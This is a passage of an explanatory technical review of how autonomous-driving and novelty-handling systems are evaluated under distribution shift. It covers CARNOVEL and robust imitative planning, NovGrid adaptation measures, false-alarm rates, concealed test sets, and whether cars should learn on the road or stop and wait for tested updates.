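*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, apparently the first driving benchmark to measure detection, recovery and adaptation separately. Systems learn from drives by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one town. They are then tested in four kinds of situation missing from those drives: turns that are not right angles, a busy town, hills and roundabouts. Each system drives each of the 27 scenes ten times.

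The researchers also developed a planner called robust imitative planning (RIP). It trains several networks on the autopilot's drives, and each network scores a possible path by how likely the autopilot would be to take it. The networks usually agree on familiar roads and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose three networks score three paths at a roundabout, where a score closer to zero is better:

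| Path | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −6 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Round the island the wrong way | −8 | −1 | −9 | −6 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Round the island the right way | −3 | −4 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 0.7 |

With network A alone, the car would drive across the island. The worst-case version of RIP judges each path by its lowest score:

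chosen path = the path y with the highest value of min over k of log q_k(y)

Here q_k(y) is the likelihood that network k gives to path y. This rule picks the right way round because no network gives it a very low score. Another version of RIP uses the average score and makes the same choice. The variance of a path's scores measures the planner's uncertainty about that path.

These are the success rates for RIP and two other systems. DIM plans with a single network of this kind, and LbC-GT uses exact data from the simulator:

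| System | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LbC-GT | 2.9% | 65.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| DIM | 74.3% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| RIP, best score | 68.6% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| RIP, average score | 84.3% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| RIP, worst score | 87.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The "best score" version judges each path by the highest score any network gives it, and it did far worse on roundabouts than the two cautious versions. Having several networks is therefore not enough, and the planner must also account for their disagreement. Filos and colleagues say RIP outperformed every other system, but LbC-GT did slightly better in the busy town. However, LbC-GT failed every roundabout despite having exact data, much as PlanT 2.0 failed at blocked roads in Fail2Drive.

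RIP searches for a new path at each step, which takes time. Choosing from 64 ready-made paths instead was 20 times as fast and worked just as well in familiar scenes. However, it was of no use in unfamiliar scenes, a failure that testing only in familiar ones would not have revealed.

### CARNOVEL's three scores

The detection score is the correlation between a system's uncertainty and its infractions over four-second windows. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. RIP's variance gave a useful warning, but DIM's measure, the improbability of its own path, did not. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres in four seconds, which is enough to stop on a dry road.

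However, this score can fall when a car starts to use its warnings. Suppose a car becomes uncertain at ten closed lanes and hits the cones at all ten, so its uncertainty predicts its infractions well. After an update, its uncertainty makes it stop at all ten. The car detects the closures as well as before and drives more safely, but the correlation disappears because there are no infractions left to predict. A tester should therefore measure detection in simulation with the car's safety response switched off.

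The recovery score is the percentage of successful manoeuvres in new scenes where systems that ignore uncertainty fail. Filos and colleagues state that RIP had a higher recovery score than the other systems, but the success rates allow only a rough estimate of it. On roundabouts, DIM succeeded in 20% of its drives and the worst-case version of RIP in 42%. If RIP succeeded wherever DIM did, then out of every 100 drives it completed 22 of the 80 that DIM failed, a recovery score of 27.5%. LbC-GT failed every roundabout, so the same driving would score 42% when compared with it. The score can therefore change a lot depending on the comparison system.

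The recovery score also combines two of the four abilities. A car that stops safely before a roundabout and stays there gets no more credit than one that drives across the island. For a closed lane, a tester would want to count safe stops and completed routes separately.

The adaptation score is the rise in success rate as a system receives more expert demonstrations. AdaRIP, an adaptive version of the RIP planner, requests a demonstration when the variance of its chosen path exceeds a threshold. It then follows the expert's path and uses it to update its networks. Its success rate on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks rose with more demonstrations. In one example, RIP became uncertain but still failed, while AdaRIP requested a demonstration, learned from it and then drove with little uncertainty.

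In these tests, the expert was CARLA's autopilot, which can respond immediately. On a real road, the expert would be a human driver, but a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. The researchers also acknowledge that AdaRIP can forget what it learned earlier and needs many demonstrations. A fuller test would therefore score the car later without the expert, on both the new roads and the original ones.

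### Later results on the benchmark

*Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a planner called DGP on the same tasks. DGP has separate modules that perceive obstacles, predict a goal a short way ahead and plan a path the car can physically follow. It succeeded on 82.9% of the unusual turns, 76.4% of the busy-town drives, 100% of the hills and 80% of the roundabouts. Its success rate was slightly lower than that of RIP's worst-case version on turns, but nearly twice as high on roundabouts.

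The researchers credit the modular design, but DGP's inputs may also explain part of the gain. The simulator gives DGP a series of points along its route, and the planner fits a smooth curve through them to describe the road. These points already lead around the island on a roundabout, but points from an old map would lead the car into the cones at a new lane closure. Francis and colleagues reported success, infractions and distance, but none of CARNOVEL's own three scores.

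CARNOVEL's tasks change the shape of the road or the amount of traffic, but the car must still follow the route, keep to the road and hit nothing. Unlike tests with unfamiliar signs or road works, they have no signs or rows of cones that override the usual rules. The roundabouts are also in a different place from the training drives, so the surroundings change along with the road. CARNOVEL has no matched familiar routes to separate these effects, whereas Fail2Drive does.

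### A learning curve with a sudden drop

A tester can plot a system's performance before, during and after a change. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) does this in a grid world where an agent has to unlock a door to reach a goal. At a chosen point, the software changes a rule without warning, for example by making a blue key open the door instead of a yellow one. The agent's reward drops, then rises again as the agent learns.

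Suppose a car successfully passes work zones on 90% of its simulated drives. A new layout then lowers its success rate to 20%. The rate is 25% after the car has learned from one drive, and it levels off at 80% after 400 drives. A car that chose its actions at random would succeed 5% of the time. NovGrid's four measures would be:

| Measure | What it means | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Performance right after the change, without learning, minus random performance | 20 − 5 = 15 points |
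| One-shot adaptive performance | Performance after one attempt | 25% |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | Final performance minus random performance | 80 − 5 = 75 points |
| Adaptive efficiency | Experience needed to reach the final level | 400 drives |

In his thesis, Balloch instead defines resilience as the best performance before the change minus the performance right after it. The car's resilience is then 90 − 20 = 70 points, and a higher number is worse. A reader who compares resilience scores from the two works would get the ranking backwards.

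Balloch and colleagues tested PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, in a grid world by swapping the keys after 500,000 steps. Resilience was only 0.0531, and performance after one attempt was 0.22. The reward levelled off at 0.8 about 300,000 steps after the change. The first 500,000 steps covered nearly 2,000 attempts, so relearning took about 1,200 if attempts stayed the same length. That many attempts is acceptable in a grid world, but not for a car learning to handle a real lane closure.

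Recovery time also doesn't show how performance changes along the way. Suppose two cars start at a 20% success rate and both reach 80% after 400 drives. One rises to 75% almost immediately and fails about 100 times, while the other stays at 20% until the end and fails about 320 times. Balloch's later experiments therefore also use the area under the reward curve, which is larger when performance improves early. His averages for adaptive efficiency include only runs that eventually levelled off on both tasks, so a method can look fast if its slowest runs never level off.

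A change doesn't always cause a drop in performance. In one of Balloch's tests, lava became safe to cross, which opened a shorter route, but Dreamer, a method that learns a model of its world, never found it. Similarly, a car might keep taking a detour after a road crew reopens a lane. Its success rate would stay the same, so it would look perfectly resilient even though it had missed the change. Testers can catch this by comparing the car's route with the best one available.

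### The cost of false alarms

A car could pass many tests of unfamiliar hazards by stopping for everything it doesn't recognize. It would avoid hitting cones and animals, but it would block the road, and the driver behind might run into it. This car would score very well if testers counted only collisions on unfamiliar routes.

The image detector that Goel and colleagues tested in Polycraft shows the trade-off between catching novelties and avoiding false alarms. When they set its threshold to catch 95% of the games with a novelty, it raised a false alarm in 68.7% of normal games. With a stricter threshold, it caught 66.5% of the novelties and raised a false alarm in 19.4% of normal games.

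Even at the first threshold, 88.7% of its alarms were correct. That sounds reassuring, but the reported rates imply that about 85% of the test games contained a novelty. On a road, real novelty is much rarer. The share of alarms that are false is

share false = f × (1 − r) / (f × (1 − r) + d × r)

where r is the share of road that contains a real novelty, d is the share of novelties that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate on ordinary road. Assume that one kilometre in 1,000 contains a real novelty and that a fleet drives 100,000 kilometres. That gives 100 kilometres with a novelty and 99,900 without:

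| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polycraft detector, catches 95% | 95 | 68,631 | 99.9% |
| Polycraft detector, stricter threshold | 67 | 19,381 | 99.7% |
| Invented detector, catches 95%, 1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| Invented detector, catches 95%, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 100 | 51% |

The Polycraft rates come from whole games, not kilometres of road, so those two rows only illustrate the arithmetic. The invented detectors are far better, but about half or more of their alarms are still false.

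A detector may still be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. The one with a 1% false-alarm rate causes about 10.5 false alarms for each novelty it catches. Ten unnecessary stops per catch would be acceptable if every catch prevented a serious crash, but many novelties are harmless, and a stop in fast traffic can itself cause a crash. A car can reduce the harm from false alarms by slowing down for a weak alarm and stopping only for a strong one. Testers should report both the share of novelties caught and the number of unnecessary stops per 1,000 ordinary kilometres, so tests need to include many routes where nothing is wrong.

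### Keeping the changes secret

Developers who know which changes a test contains can prepare for them, even unintentionally. Goel and colleagues guarded against this with what they call a novelty firewall. Their Polycraft evaluation had 288 novelties in ten categories, including all eight SAIL-ON levels. The developers knew 216 of them. A separate evaluation team concealed the other 72 and ran the tests.

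The team also varied when the novelty appeared in each series of 50 games an agent played, introducing it after a random number of normal games, between 5 and 20. A few series had no novelty. A detection counted as correct only if the agent first reported a novelty after it appeared, so an agent could not score well by always raising an alarm or by learning when to expect the novelty.

A separate test of the image detector on concealed novelties revealed a false-alarm rate that the developers could not have learned from their own test set. They had chosen the stricter threshold using novelties they knew, and 95% of alarms in that test were correct. In the concealed test, the detector caught more of the novelties (84.9% instead of 66.5%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 19.4% to 29.5%, and only 85.1% of its alarms were correct. Most of the drop from 95% occurred because a smaller share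 of games in the concealed test contained novelties. With the original mix of games, about 94% of alarms would have been correct.

Hiding test cases keeps developers from studying failures they can't see. It is also less effective if developers get detailed feedback after every attempt and revise the system each time. For a driving benchmark, an independent team could prepare a new set of private routes for each round, mix lane closures with ordinary routes, and publish the set afterwards.

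### Learning on the road or stopping

Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, argue that systems should keep learning after deployment, on their own initiative, instead of waiting for engineers to retrain them. Their main reason is that the real world always contains things missing from the training data. In one example, a self-driving car meets an unfamiliar black patch on the road and asks its passenger what it is. The passenger says it is tar, and the car remembers this. The car might also copy a vehicle ahead that crosses the patch safely.

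Some evidence suggests that learning during operation can help when an agent's existing knowledge fails. In four game situations that Goel and colleagues designed to require learning, their basic agent completed between 0% and 5% of its tasks. With a component that learned during the test, it completed between 10% and 59%, but it still failed most of the time in three of the four situations. Its failures also harmed nobody, whereas a vehicle that fails while learning could injure people.

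The tar example from Liu and colleagues also shows the danger, because the car crosses shiny black surfaces safely many times and then slips on one. The passenger may be wrong or asleep, and the vehicle ahead may be breaking a rule. The researchers accept that learning by trial and error is extremely hard on real roads because a car can't undo its actions. They built a chatbot to demonstrate their approach, and a chatbot's wrong guesses usually do little harm.

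The alternative is for the car to slow down or stop, record what happened, and wait for developers to test an update before it drives through such a place by itself. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend slowing or stopping as a car's default response to a novel object. The case for waiting is that a network that changes during a drive has not been tested in its new form. It may handle closed lanes better but junctions worse, much as the networks that adapted to night scenes in SHIFT got worse by day. If every car learned separately, developers would also have to check thousands of different versions.

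But stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a fast motorway lane or in front of an ambulance creates a new hazard. The car also has to notice the problem before it can stop, so this rule would not have protected the systems that drove into walls in Fail2Drive. Waiting for an update can also take too long. A crew may finish its road works before the developers finish testing the update, and in the meantime every car in the fleet stops at the same cones.

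Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as "learning". A car can remember that a lane is closed, or lower its speed when its tyres lose grip, without changing its networks. Developers can test such adjustments in advance and set limits on them. Changing the networks during a drive is much harder to justify, because none of these studies shows that a car can do so on public roads without forgetting old skills or causing accidents while it learns. For now, it is better to let the car make tested adjustments and get human help when it is stuck, and to leave retraining to the developers.

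A tester could check this judgement in a simulator by sending two versions of the same car through a series of new lane closures. One version would learn during each drive, and the other would stop and wait for a tested update. The tester would count each version's collisions and how many minutes it blocked the road, then run both again on the ordinary routes they could drive before.
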